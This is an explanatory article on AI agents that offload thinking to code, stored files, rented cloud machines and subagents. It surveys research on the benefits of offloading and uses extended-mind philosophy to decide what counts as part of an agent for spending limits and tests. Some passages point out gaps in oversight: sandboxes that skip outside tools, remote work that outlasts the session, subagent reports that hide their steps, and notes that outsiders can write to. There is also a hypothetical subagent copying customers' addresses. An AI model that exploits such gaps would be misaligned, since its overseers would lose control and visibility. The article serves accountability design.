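# AI agents that think with code, rented computers and helper agents: limits, measurement and accountability

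## How an agent's thinking moves outside the model

A language-model agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The model writes text that calls for programs or searches. The software runs them and returns the results as text, which the model uses to propose the next step. Companies sell these agents for programming, research and office work.

Much of the work behind an agent's answer can happen outside the model. A program can do the arithmetic, a file can supply a figure worked out last month, a rented computer can search through millions of possibilities, and a second agent can read the documents. Offloading means having something other than the model's own text generation work out part of a problem. Anyone who has to limit an agent, measure what it can do or answer for its conduct has to account for offloading, because a limit or test that covers only the model misses the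 offloaded work.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's model family. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, in one run. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* listed windows of one million tokens for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and 200,000 for some others. It also listed a cap of 128,000 output tokens per request for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

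On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, keeping no memory from one call to the next. The harness, the software around the model, runs it in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and starts helper agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Usage of the term varies, however. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which calls the model and decides when to stop, from the scaffold, the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. It also notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. This broader usage suits an overseer better, since both layers shape what the agent does.

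*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, with four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running. It needs a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, an interface through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself, and active management of what enters and leaves the context window. It also needs at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience. For example, a harness meets this last condition if it blocks the next call once the budget runs out, but not if it only asks the model in the prompt to stay within budget.

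*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows the same cycle but also checks the length of the accumulated text after each result. If the text has passed a threshold, the harness compacts it before the next call by replacing the history with something shorter.

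Since the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness sends the history again each time. If an agent makes 100 calls and writes 2,000 tokens in each, it writes 200,000 tokens in total. Unless the harness drops or compacts some of the history, it also sends the model 9.9 million tokens of the agent's own earlier text, not counting instructions or tool results. Providers reduce the repeated work with prompt caching, which reuses the computation from an earlier call when the new prompt begins with exactly the old one. Bolin explains that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. The number of tokens an agent writes therefore does not determine how much computation the model performed.

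That computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model on a task. An ordinary program that the agent starts counts as neither, and the agent can use the same tokens to start a program that runs for a second or one that runs for a week.

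### An agent that thinks for free

The word "agent" came to this field, along with a standard picture of what an agent is, from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, the agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a state S and takes an action A, and the environment returns a reward R and a new state. A history of the process lists these states, actions and rewards in order (S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on), with no entry for the agent's thinking.

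The mathematics leaves thinking out in the same way. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the chance of moving from state s to state s′ as

κ(s′ | s) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

where π(a | s) is the agent's policy, the probability that it picks action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment then moves to s′. The policy enters only through the actions it yields. One policy might take a microsecond to evaluate and another a month on a supercomputer, and if they pick the same actions they produce the same history.

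Ramstedt and Pal describe this interaction as turn-based, because the environment pauses while the agent selects an action. A turn-based model suits board games but is poorly suited to driving, where traffic keeps moving while the agent decides. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls this the "pause-able environment" assumption and finds it inappropriate where an agent plans with a complex model. Ramstedt and Pal propose an alternative in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action while the environment keeps changing. Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading control algorithm, performed worse when they tested it under these conditions. Their approach accounts for the time the agent takes to choose, but it assumes that all deliberation happens inside the agent, which is no longer true when the agent uses tools.

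An agent can do some of its thinking outside the model by running a program. For example, a scheduling agent's state might consist of a delivery network, with its vans, depots and orders, and the text in the agent's context window. The agent outputs the action "run this program", and the program compares timetables for an hour. The next state has the same vans, depots and orders, plus a new line of text giving the cheapest timetable found so far. The step was formally an action, since the agent sent out a signal and received an observation. But its purpose was deliberation, because it gave the agent a better idea of what to recommend without changing the delivery network. The thinking happened in the environment and used an hour of processor time there.

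The formalism can accommodate this. The textbook chapter allows that some actions might be "totally mental or computational", and that the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places for different purposes. Its general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. The program's result is therefore part of the environment, because the agent can choose which program to run but not what a correct run will print. But this means the diagram can't be used to separate an agent's thinking from its acting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the location of the boundary as a design choice that affects performance, and leaves aside the philosophical dispute over whether an outside aid can be part of a mind.

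### Four routes out of the model

An agent offloads thinking only by sending tokens out as a tool call and getting tokens back as a result. Methods of offloading differ in what handles the call.

When an agent runs code, the model writes a program, and the harness runs it and returns what it prints, including error messages. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that the model proposes a procedure, while the harness executes it, stores intermediate results and feeds the outcome into later reasoning. The length of a program is a poor guide to how much it computes, since twenty lines of code can set off a trillion operations and return a single number. Codex's tool for running commands accepts a time limit along with the command, so a harness can limit how long a program runs without estimating how much it computes.

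**Reading and writing stored results.** The agent sends a query or a file name and gets back a passage or a row of figures. Retrieval takes little computation, and the work behind the stored result may have been done months earlier, on somebody else's machine and for another purpose. The agent can also save a result for a later call or session to load. Zhou and colleagues describe the gain as a move from recall to recognition, because the agent fetches past knowledge from a searchable store instead of regenerating it from the model's parameters. The harness loads only a selection, since whatever it loads takes up room in the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for itself as it works, and according to Anthropic's *Glossary* for the product, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index load at the start of every session.

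An agent can rent computers from a cloud provider, a company that hires out machines over the internet. This resembles running code, except that it costs money and the machine can keep working after the tool call ends. The agent requests a certain number and type of machine, supplies credentials that authorise the spending, and receives an address or a job number. It then sends a program and data, and collects the results later. Nothing need pass through the model in between. Claude Code's cloud sessions also let the agent's work continue on remote machines after the user closes the laptop, but the user starts the session, whereas an agent with its own credentials can order the machines itself. Limits on the local machine do not automatically apply to work done elsewhere. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the command tool that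 Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

**Starting subagents.** A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, with its own context window and often its own tools. The parent agent sends a description of the task, and the subagent runs its own loop and returns a report. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on designing rockets with agents, describes the usual mechanism, in which the harness appends a summary of the subagent's final response to the parent's conversation. The parent receives none of the intermediate steps. This keeps long explorations out of the parent's window, as designers intend, but it also makes the parent's history a poor guide to how much work the subagent did.

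Hugging Face points out that a subagent, unlike a program with a fixed procedure, can reason, use tools and call further subagents. A subagent's thinking can therefore move outside the model by the same four routes. Some products limit this. According to *Subagents*, the documentation for a feature from the database company ClickHouse, an agent can start copies of itself, but a parent can list at most ten subagents, a chain can extend at most five hops from the first agent, and a run can use at most fifty different subagents. The only other limit listed is a hundred subagent configurations per request. None of these limits caps tokens or operations.

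### The delivery timetable

In an invented example, a team that runs a delivery network asks an agent for the cheapest timetable that delivers every order on time. The team will decide whether to adopt it. The agent writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning, code and messages. It runs an optimisation program for one hour on 64 processor cores and looks up a table of results from earlier scheduling work. It starts 20 subagents, one for each region, and each of them also writes 200,000 tokens. It then rents eight graphics processors, the chips that run most AI computation, for ten hours to search a larger set of timetables. Finally, it returns one timetable and a page of explanation.

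| Part of the work | Amount | What returns to the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's own text | 200,000 tokens | Stays in its window until the harness compacts it |
| Optimisation program | 64 cores × 1 hour = 64 core-hours | The best timetable found and its cost |
| Table of earlier results | One lookup | The matching rows |
| Subagents | 20 × 200,000 = 4,000,000 tokens | 20 short reports |
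| Rented graphics processors | 8 × 10 hours = 80 processor-hours | A file of results |

The first agent wrote 200,000 tokens, which is about 700,000 characters at 3.5 characters per token, or about the length of a long novel. With a cap of 128,000 output tokens per request, writing that much takes at least two calls, and the text would fill a 200,000-token context window, leaving no room for the team's request. The subagents wrote another four million tokens, so the first agent's share was less than 5 per cent of the total. A limit of 200,000 tokens per agent would not have stopped the job, because all 21 agents stayed within it.

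The team will probably first ask how much was computed. The computation is measured partly in tokens, partly in core-hours and partly in GPU-hours, so a single total in FLOP needs a conversion rate for each. The team also has to decide how to count the computation behind the table of earlier results, since it took place before the job began and may serve many other jobs.

It is unclear which of these steps were actions. No van moved, and every step served only to find a better proposal, but the agent spent money, occupied another company's machines and started 20 more agents, any of which could have used its tools for something other than thinking.

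Finally, somebody has to be accountable when something goes wrong. Suppose one subagent copied customers' addresses to the rented machines, or the bill was ten times what the team expected. The team is the agent's principal, the party it works for, but the company that trained the model, the supplier of the harness and the cloud provider also played a part. The first agent's history holds 20 short reports, and these may not show which subagent copied the addresses.

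## What running code, using stored results and delegating each add

The first agent in the timetable example could have done the whole job inside the model by writing more text. Extra text improves accuracy, but the gains can be small. In *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), letting a coding agent take 45 more turns per task raised the share of software issues it resolved from 34.0 to 36.6 per cent. Offloading is worthwhile when it improves accuracy more than extra text would for the same money or time, and that depends on the task.

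### Running code

In 2022, *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao et al.) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen et al.) had a language model write its reasoning as a program, which an interpreter then ran to do the calculation. A model working through a long calculation in text can make a mistake at any step, while an interpreter carries out each step as written.

Code also saves tokens. Suppose a van has to visit 15 stops by the shortest route. There are about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and a standard method finds the best one in about 7 million elementary steps. A program for that method takes a few hundred tokens. Writing out the steps in text, at ten tokens each, would take more than 70 million tokens, which is over seventy times the size of a one-million-token context window.

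Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, turn this advantage into two theorems. They compare a model that only writes text with the same model connected to an outside tool such as a Python interpreter. A trajectory y is the full record of one attempt at a problem x, including any tool results. The model's empirical support is the set of trajectories that it produces with at least some small probability ε:

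supp_ε(q) = { y : q(y | x) ≥ ε }

The first theorem states that, for some ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's. The proof uses a problem whose solution needs the output of a random oracle, an idealised function that assigns each input a random but fixed string of m bits. The tool-using model can call the function and read the string, but the text-only model has to guess it, so its chance of producing the same correct trajectory is smaller by a factor of 2^m. With m = 100, that factor is more than 10^30. According to an earlier result that Lin and Xu build on, reinforcement learning in text alone would not close the gap, because it only changes how often a model produces trajectories it could already produce.

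However, ordinary programs are not random oracles, and a model could in principle work through their steps in text. For this case, the second theorem shows that, for any token budget, some strategies fit the budget only with the tool once the problem is large enough. A loop that checks N numbers takes a few dozen tokens as code, whatever N is, but the number of tokens needed to check them in text grows in proportion to N. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes one line of code, while sketching the work in text takes on the order of n² tokens and writing out every operation takes on the order of n³.

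Two assumptions limit this comparison. The equations must already be in a file, because copying a million coefficients into the program would use up the tokens the program was supposed to save. The budget also covers only the prompt, the model's text and the tool's inputs and outputs, not the interpreter's work, so the theorem shows that code saves tokens but not that it saves computation.

Lin and Xu tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they trained to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The test problems came from two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

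| Problem set | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 91.2% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 72.3% |

Sixteen attempts with Python matched or beat 256 attempts without it. Each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens, so the text-only model could use up to 4.2 million tokens per problem and the tool-using model about 262,000. Part of the gap may come from training, because the tool-using model had been trained with reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the text-only model in this comparison as plain Qwen3-8B.

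At 256 attempts, the tool-using model solved 15.4 per cent of the Omni-MATH problems that the text-only model could not, and failed on 1.8 per cent that the text-only model could solve. In the proof, the tool-using model does no worse than the text-only model because it can always ignore the tool, but a trained model may not ignore it when it should.

The gains extended beyond heavy arithmetic. On the most abstract problems, the tool-using model still led by about 9 per cent at 256 attempts. In one problem about polygons inscribed in a circle, it derived an equation by ordinary reasoning and then wrote a program to test all 10,000 combinations of side counts. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier code calls, the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

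### Using stored results

Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search and external memory. A model that has not memorised a passage would have to guess it token by token, as with the random string, but a search tool can return it in one call. Similarly, an algorithm that needs more working memory than the context window can hold may keep that memory in a file and read a little at each step.

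*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) measured how far this helps with long inputs. The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a running Python session instead of putting it in the context window. The model starts with little more than the input's length and a short extract. It then writes code to search or slice the variable, and receives only the beginning of the printed output. The code can also call a language model on any slice of the input (a "sub-call"). At recursion depth 0 there are no sub-calls. At depth 1 the sub-calls go to an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called model has its own Python session and can make further calls.

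The scores below are percentages for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. The answer to each BrowseComp-Plus question lies in a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG questions depend on nearly every line of the input, and OOLONG-Pairs questions on nearly every pair of lines.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
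|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input stored outside, depth 0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the input far exceeds GPT-5's 272,000-token window, almost all of the gain came from storing the text outside the window and searching it with code. On OOLONG, the same step lowered the score because a search returns only a few lines and the question needs nearly all of them. An agent with a conventional search tool also did worse on OOLONG (38.0) than the plain model.

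A stored result can also be wrong for the question at hand. For example, a table of delivery costs computed before a depot closed will give precise figures for the old network. An agent can save computation by reusing the table, but something has to check that the inputs are still the same. Whether the table is worth computing in advance depends on how often agents will reuse it.

### Models that call themselves

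Sub-calls recovered the loss on OOLONG. In successful runs the model wrote a loop that sent the lines to a language model for labelling, then counted the labels in code. This division of work is sensible because labelling takes judgement and the count must be exact.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a recursive call, in which the parent waits while the called model works in its own context and returns only its answer, as a subagent does. If the called model never returns, the whole computation has no result, so a harness that allows recursion needs its own limit on depth or time.

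Recursion from inside a program also removes a limit on delegation. An agent that describes each subtask in text can start only as many helpers as its tokens allow. With a loop, it can use a few tokens to start one call for every pair of lines in an input, and an input of 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that the median recursive run cost less than a plain call to the model, but that a few runaway runs made the average higher. They leave controlling the cost of sub-calls to future work.

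Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 on the hardest inputs but hurt weaker models. On questions about code repositories, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 at depth 0 and 44.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming errors that spread through the sub-calls. Recursion can also fail when the model divides the problem badly. On a benchmark of long chains of reasoning, recursion raised GPT-5.2's score from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent on chess problems but lowered it from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent on mathematics. Adding hints on how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0 per cent.

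Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other open models and got mixed results. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. On the easy task of finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 100 to 70 at depth 2, and its average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. DeepSeek improved on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, but Wang attributes the zero to wrongly formatted answers in the debugging notes, so the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, and the OOLONG inputs were at most 65,536 tokens long. The results suggest that recursion adds little when a model can already handle the input.

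### Delegating to subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts three to five subagents in parallel and combines their reports. On the company's internal research evaluation, a system led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one item after another and failed. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent.

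Anthropic also reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent uses about four times as many as a chat, so the group uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The company attributes the gains mainly to these extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 per cent figure therefore combines the benefit of separate contexts with the benefit of using more tokens. A measure of uplift, the gain that tools or helpers add to the same model, has to separate the two.

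*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with groups of agents on questions that require several linked facts, using equal numbers of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat five kinds of group across three model families, unless something degraded its use of context.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a broader comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with tools, prompts and computing budgets matched. On financial analysis, a group with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The work was easy to divide, since one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings. On planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every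 kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a group used its budget on a recipe researcher and an inventory checker that the task did not need. Averaged over all six benchmarks, groups scored 0.3 per cent below single agents, but results varied too widely for this average to predict the result on any one task.

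Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score. This threshold was correct in 94 per cent of cases on two of the benchmarks. But the statistical term behind it was no longer significant when they allowed for results from the same benchmark being similar, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Their finding that agents working without a coordinator amplify errors 17.2 times also needs care, because it comes from an analysis of the tokens in execution logs. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 when agents worked in groups.

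The newest models in that study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the advantage of groups of agents shrinks as models improve. For tasks that fit comfortably in one context window, the case for subagents may therefore be weaker now than in these experiments.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. A single agent that holds all the information should do at least as well as a group, because a summary can lose information but not add any. This holds only if the agent uses a long context well, which models often fail to do. In their model, delegation does better when giving each agent a shorter context prevents more errors than the handoffs introduce. On the same total budget, several parallel attempts eventually beat one longer attempt if the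 chance that they all fail together is lower than the level at which the longer attempt's error rate stops falling.

Handoffs lose information in both directions. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added rules to the prompts about how many to use.

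The best number of agents depends on which resource the overseer wants to save. On web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the group grew. Kim and colleagues held total tokens fixed and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning.

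### Choosing a route

An overseer can start by running a single agent on a sample of the work. If that agent usually succeeds, extra agents can add little. After this test, the choice depends on three properties of the task.

If the task needs exact calculation or a search through many cases, the agent should write a program. Subagents are likely to help if the task divides into parts that don't need each other's intermediate results and there is too much material for one context window. If the steps depend on each other, one agent should do them all, even if that uses more tokens. All of these approaches are safer when results are easy to verify, because a checker can discard an outdated stored result or a bad subagent report. Easy verification also determines whether making many attempts is useful. A pass@k score counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, but someone still has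 to pick out the correct one.

The timetable needs exact calculation, so the core of the job belongs in a program. A short program can confirm that a timetable delivers every order on time and add up its cost, but it cannot easily confirm that no cheaper timetable exists. The table of earlier results is a good source of starting points because the agent can recalculate their costs with today's orders. The rented graphics processors are also useful because any improvement they find is easy to confirm. But the results don't show how far the best timetable found is from the optimum, so the team has to decide in advance how much an extra saving is worth.

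The 20 regional subagents are harder to justify. The task divides cleanly if each region has its own vans, but if regions share vans, two subagents can schedule the same van for eight o'clock and return reports that each look correct. The clash appears only when the first agent combines them. It would be better for the subagents to read each region's contracts and road restrictions and return the rules in a fixed format, and for one program to plan the whole network. But if a subagent leaves out a restriction, the checking program will approve timetables that break it, so somebody should compare a sample of the rules with the original documents.

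## Deciding what counts as part of the agent

The timetable job used a model, a harness, an optimisation program, a table of old results, 20 subagents and eight rented processors. Somebody has to decide which of these belong to the agent, because the effect of a spending limit and the result of a capability test both depend on the agent boundary, the line between the agent and its surroundings. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether a notebook or a computer can be part of a person's mind. Their debate produced conditions that an overseer can apply to files and servers.

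### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with a person who looks at shapes on a screen and judges whether each would fit a socket. In one version she rotates the shape in her head, and in another she can also press a button that rotates it on the screen a little faster. In a third, set in the future, she has a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer did. Clark and Chalmers think using the implant is clearly on a par with rotating the shape in her head. But pressing the button involves the same computation as using the implant, except that the work is spread across a person and a machine. They ask what could justify treating it differently, since whether the skull matters is what is in dispute. The example comes from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's study of Tetris players, who often rotate a piece to find out whether it fits.

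"The Extended Mind" argues that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Later writers call this the parity principle.

One objection is that real thinking must be portable, and someone can take a computer away. Clark and Chalmers reply that the connection only has to be reliable. Sleep and drink also impair the brain at times, and if someone plugged an extra memory module into her brain for an afternoon, it would be part of her thinking for that afternoon.

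They then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook. If we said instead that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra clause about the notebook, which they call "one step too many". They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook says 51st Street. He goes to 51st Street, so the difference between the two men's beliefs lies outside their heads.

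Four features of the case make the notebook count:

1. When the information would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers treat the first three features as crucial but doubt that the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. The idea of an extended belief applies less clearly as these features drop away, and in intermediate cases whether something counts as a belief may depend on the context in which someone asks. They expect the internet to lack several of the features for most people.

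### Objections and replies

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of a process because it interacts with that process. The nerve endings that trigger a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa argue that whether an object can be part of thinking depends on its own nature, so the debate needs a "mark of the cognitive". Their candidate is content that does not derive from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and written words get their meaning the same way, but they hold that a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They accept that minds could extend beyond the brain and argue only that,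 on current evidence, human minds do not.

Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, answers the joke by noting that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think either, yet it is part of a system that does. The conditions on Otto's notebook distinguish objects that are part of a thinking system from objects the system merely uses, and they do not imply that the notebook thinks. Clark adds that even given an agreed mark of the cognitive, some form of coupling would still have to determine which system a part belongs to. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against both charges.

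Clark answers the joke, but he does not show that his conditions are the right ones. His last point applies well to software. A cloud provider's processor may serve one customer this hour and another the next, and its internal design does not determine whose work it is doing. The proposed mark of the cognitive is less useful here, because philosophers also dispute whether a language model's own text has underived meaning. A test that excludes the agent's notes for lacking such meaning might exclude the model too. The warning against the fallacy still holds, since an agent can use a service constantly without the service becoming part of it.

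Another response accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings but keeps the thinking inside the person. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, calls this embedded cognition. If you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room, you can find her with a quick look for signs of life, without comparing what you see to a detailed stored image of her. The room makes the problem easier without becoming part of your mind. Rupert also rejects the argument that if we need B to understand A, B must be part of A. Historians need the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but it was not part of the invasion. Since the embedded view explains the same behaviour with less revision of ordinary ideas, he would give it up only if the extended view explained more.

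He thinks the extended view explains less about memory. He argues that notebooks and internal memory work too differently to be one kind of thing, since someone who wrote down every remark in a conversation and leafed through the pages before replying would be a poor partner. This argument is weaker for language-model agents, because they do converse this way, rereading the written record at every call. They resemble the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, annotated photographs and tattoos. Clark uses him as an example in *Memento's Revenge*.

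Rupert's other argument concerns cognitive bloat, the worry that the mind will include every source a person can reach. Anyone with a phone can call directory enquiries and will usually accept the number they hear. By the first three conditions, Otto would already believe the phone number of everyone listed, which is absurd. The fourth condition rules out these beliefs, since Otto never consciously accepted those numbers in the past. But conscious acceptance happens inside the head, so this condition gives the head a special status again, and it becomes more natural to describe the notebook as a tool that the mind uses. Rupert grants that a defender can accept this consequence and still call the notebook part of the mind, but he sees little reason left to do so.

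Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, locates the problem in parity itself. Arguments from parity lead either to bloat, where too many things count as part of the mind, or to a deadlock over how finely to describe the function that inside and outside processes are supposed to share. A telephone directory counts as memory if memory is anything that stores and returns information, but nothing outside a brain counts if memory must have the particular quirks of human recall. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* adds that someone who thinks minds stay inside heads can adopt an internalist parity principle, and that choosing between the two principles requires deciding beforehand whether the mind extends.

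Later defenders stopped requiring aids to resemble the brain. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes this "second wave", in which a tool extends thinking by adding something the brain lacks. Actors at the Globe Theatre, for example, used the stage, props and written plots of the plays to remember an enormous number of parts. Osler also prefers to treat integration as a matter of degree. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, she lists dimensions such as how intense the information flow is, how durable the connection is, how much the user trusts the tool, and how far it is personalised. Otto's notebook scores high on these, while a metro map used on a short visit to a city scores low.

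This fits a language model with a code interpreter better than parity does, because the interpreter is useful precisely where it works differently from the model. But a scale of integration has no definite cutoff, and a limit or a test requires one. An overseer can use the scale to decide which resources to examine first, but has to choose the cutoff on other grounds.

### A file, an interpreter, a search engine and a server

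Only the fourth condition has to change for software. It refers to conscious acceptance, which we can replace with a requirement that the agent itself wrote or approved the entry. We can check this without settling whether the model is conscious. The table applies the amended conditions to a typical harness.

| Resource | Consulted whenever relevant | Easy to reach | Accepted automatically | Written or approved by the agent |
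|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch file | Yes, if the harness loads it | Yes | Probably | Yes, if nobody else can write to it |
| Code interpreter | For calculations, often | Yes | Probably | The program, but not its result |
| Search engine | No | Yes | Varies, and should not be automatic | No |
| Rented server | Only while rented | Needs credentials and money | Probably | The program, but not its result |
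| Subagent | Depends on the harness | Yes | Varies | The instructions, but not the report |

The column on automatic acceptance is the least certain, because it depends on the model and its instructions as well as on the resource.

The scratch file comes closest to Otto's notebook. When the harness loads the notes at the start of every session, as Claude Code does with the first part of its index, the agent cannot forget to consult them. The comparison is weaker for notes that the agent must choose to open. Like Otto and Twin Otto, two copies of the same model in the same harness can behave differently because their notes differ, so testing one copy does not necessarily show how the other will behave. The difference can grow with use. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) describes agents that adjust their own instructions and write reusable skills, which are task-specific instructions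 paired with resources such as code.

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. An overseer has to answer it, because an outsider who can write to the agent's notes can steer the agent. The fourth condition, that the agent endorsed the entry in the past, is therefore worth keeping for oversight, even if philosophers have good reasons to doubt it. The harness should record who wrote each entry and treat any the agent did not write as outside input.

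The conditions fit the interpreter badly because they describe stored beliefs, and an interpreter mainly carries out a process. Adams and Aizawa similarly object that a mathematician does not retrieve information from a pencil. The example of the rotating shape is a better guide. If the model had added up the delivery costs in its own text, we would count the addition as part of its reasoning, so by parity the same addition in Python counts too. There is therefore a good case for treating an interpreter that the harness always supplies as part of the agent, at least while it runs.

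The search engine does not count as part of the agent, because the agent consults it only for some questions, other people wrote the pages, and an agent that believed everything it found there would be badly designed. A tool that searches the agent's own notes should be classified the same way as the notes.

It is harder to decide whether rented processors count as part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less willing to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook just once, and a machine rented for ten hours resembles that guidebook. But they also count a memory module as part of a person's thinking while it is plugged in. On that reasoning, the search through timetables is part of the agent's thinking for the ten hours it lasts, and the machine stops being part of the agent when the rental ends. If the agent saves the results in its own files,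 they become part of its notes.

### When the helper is an agent too

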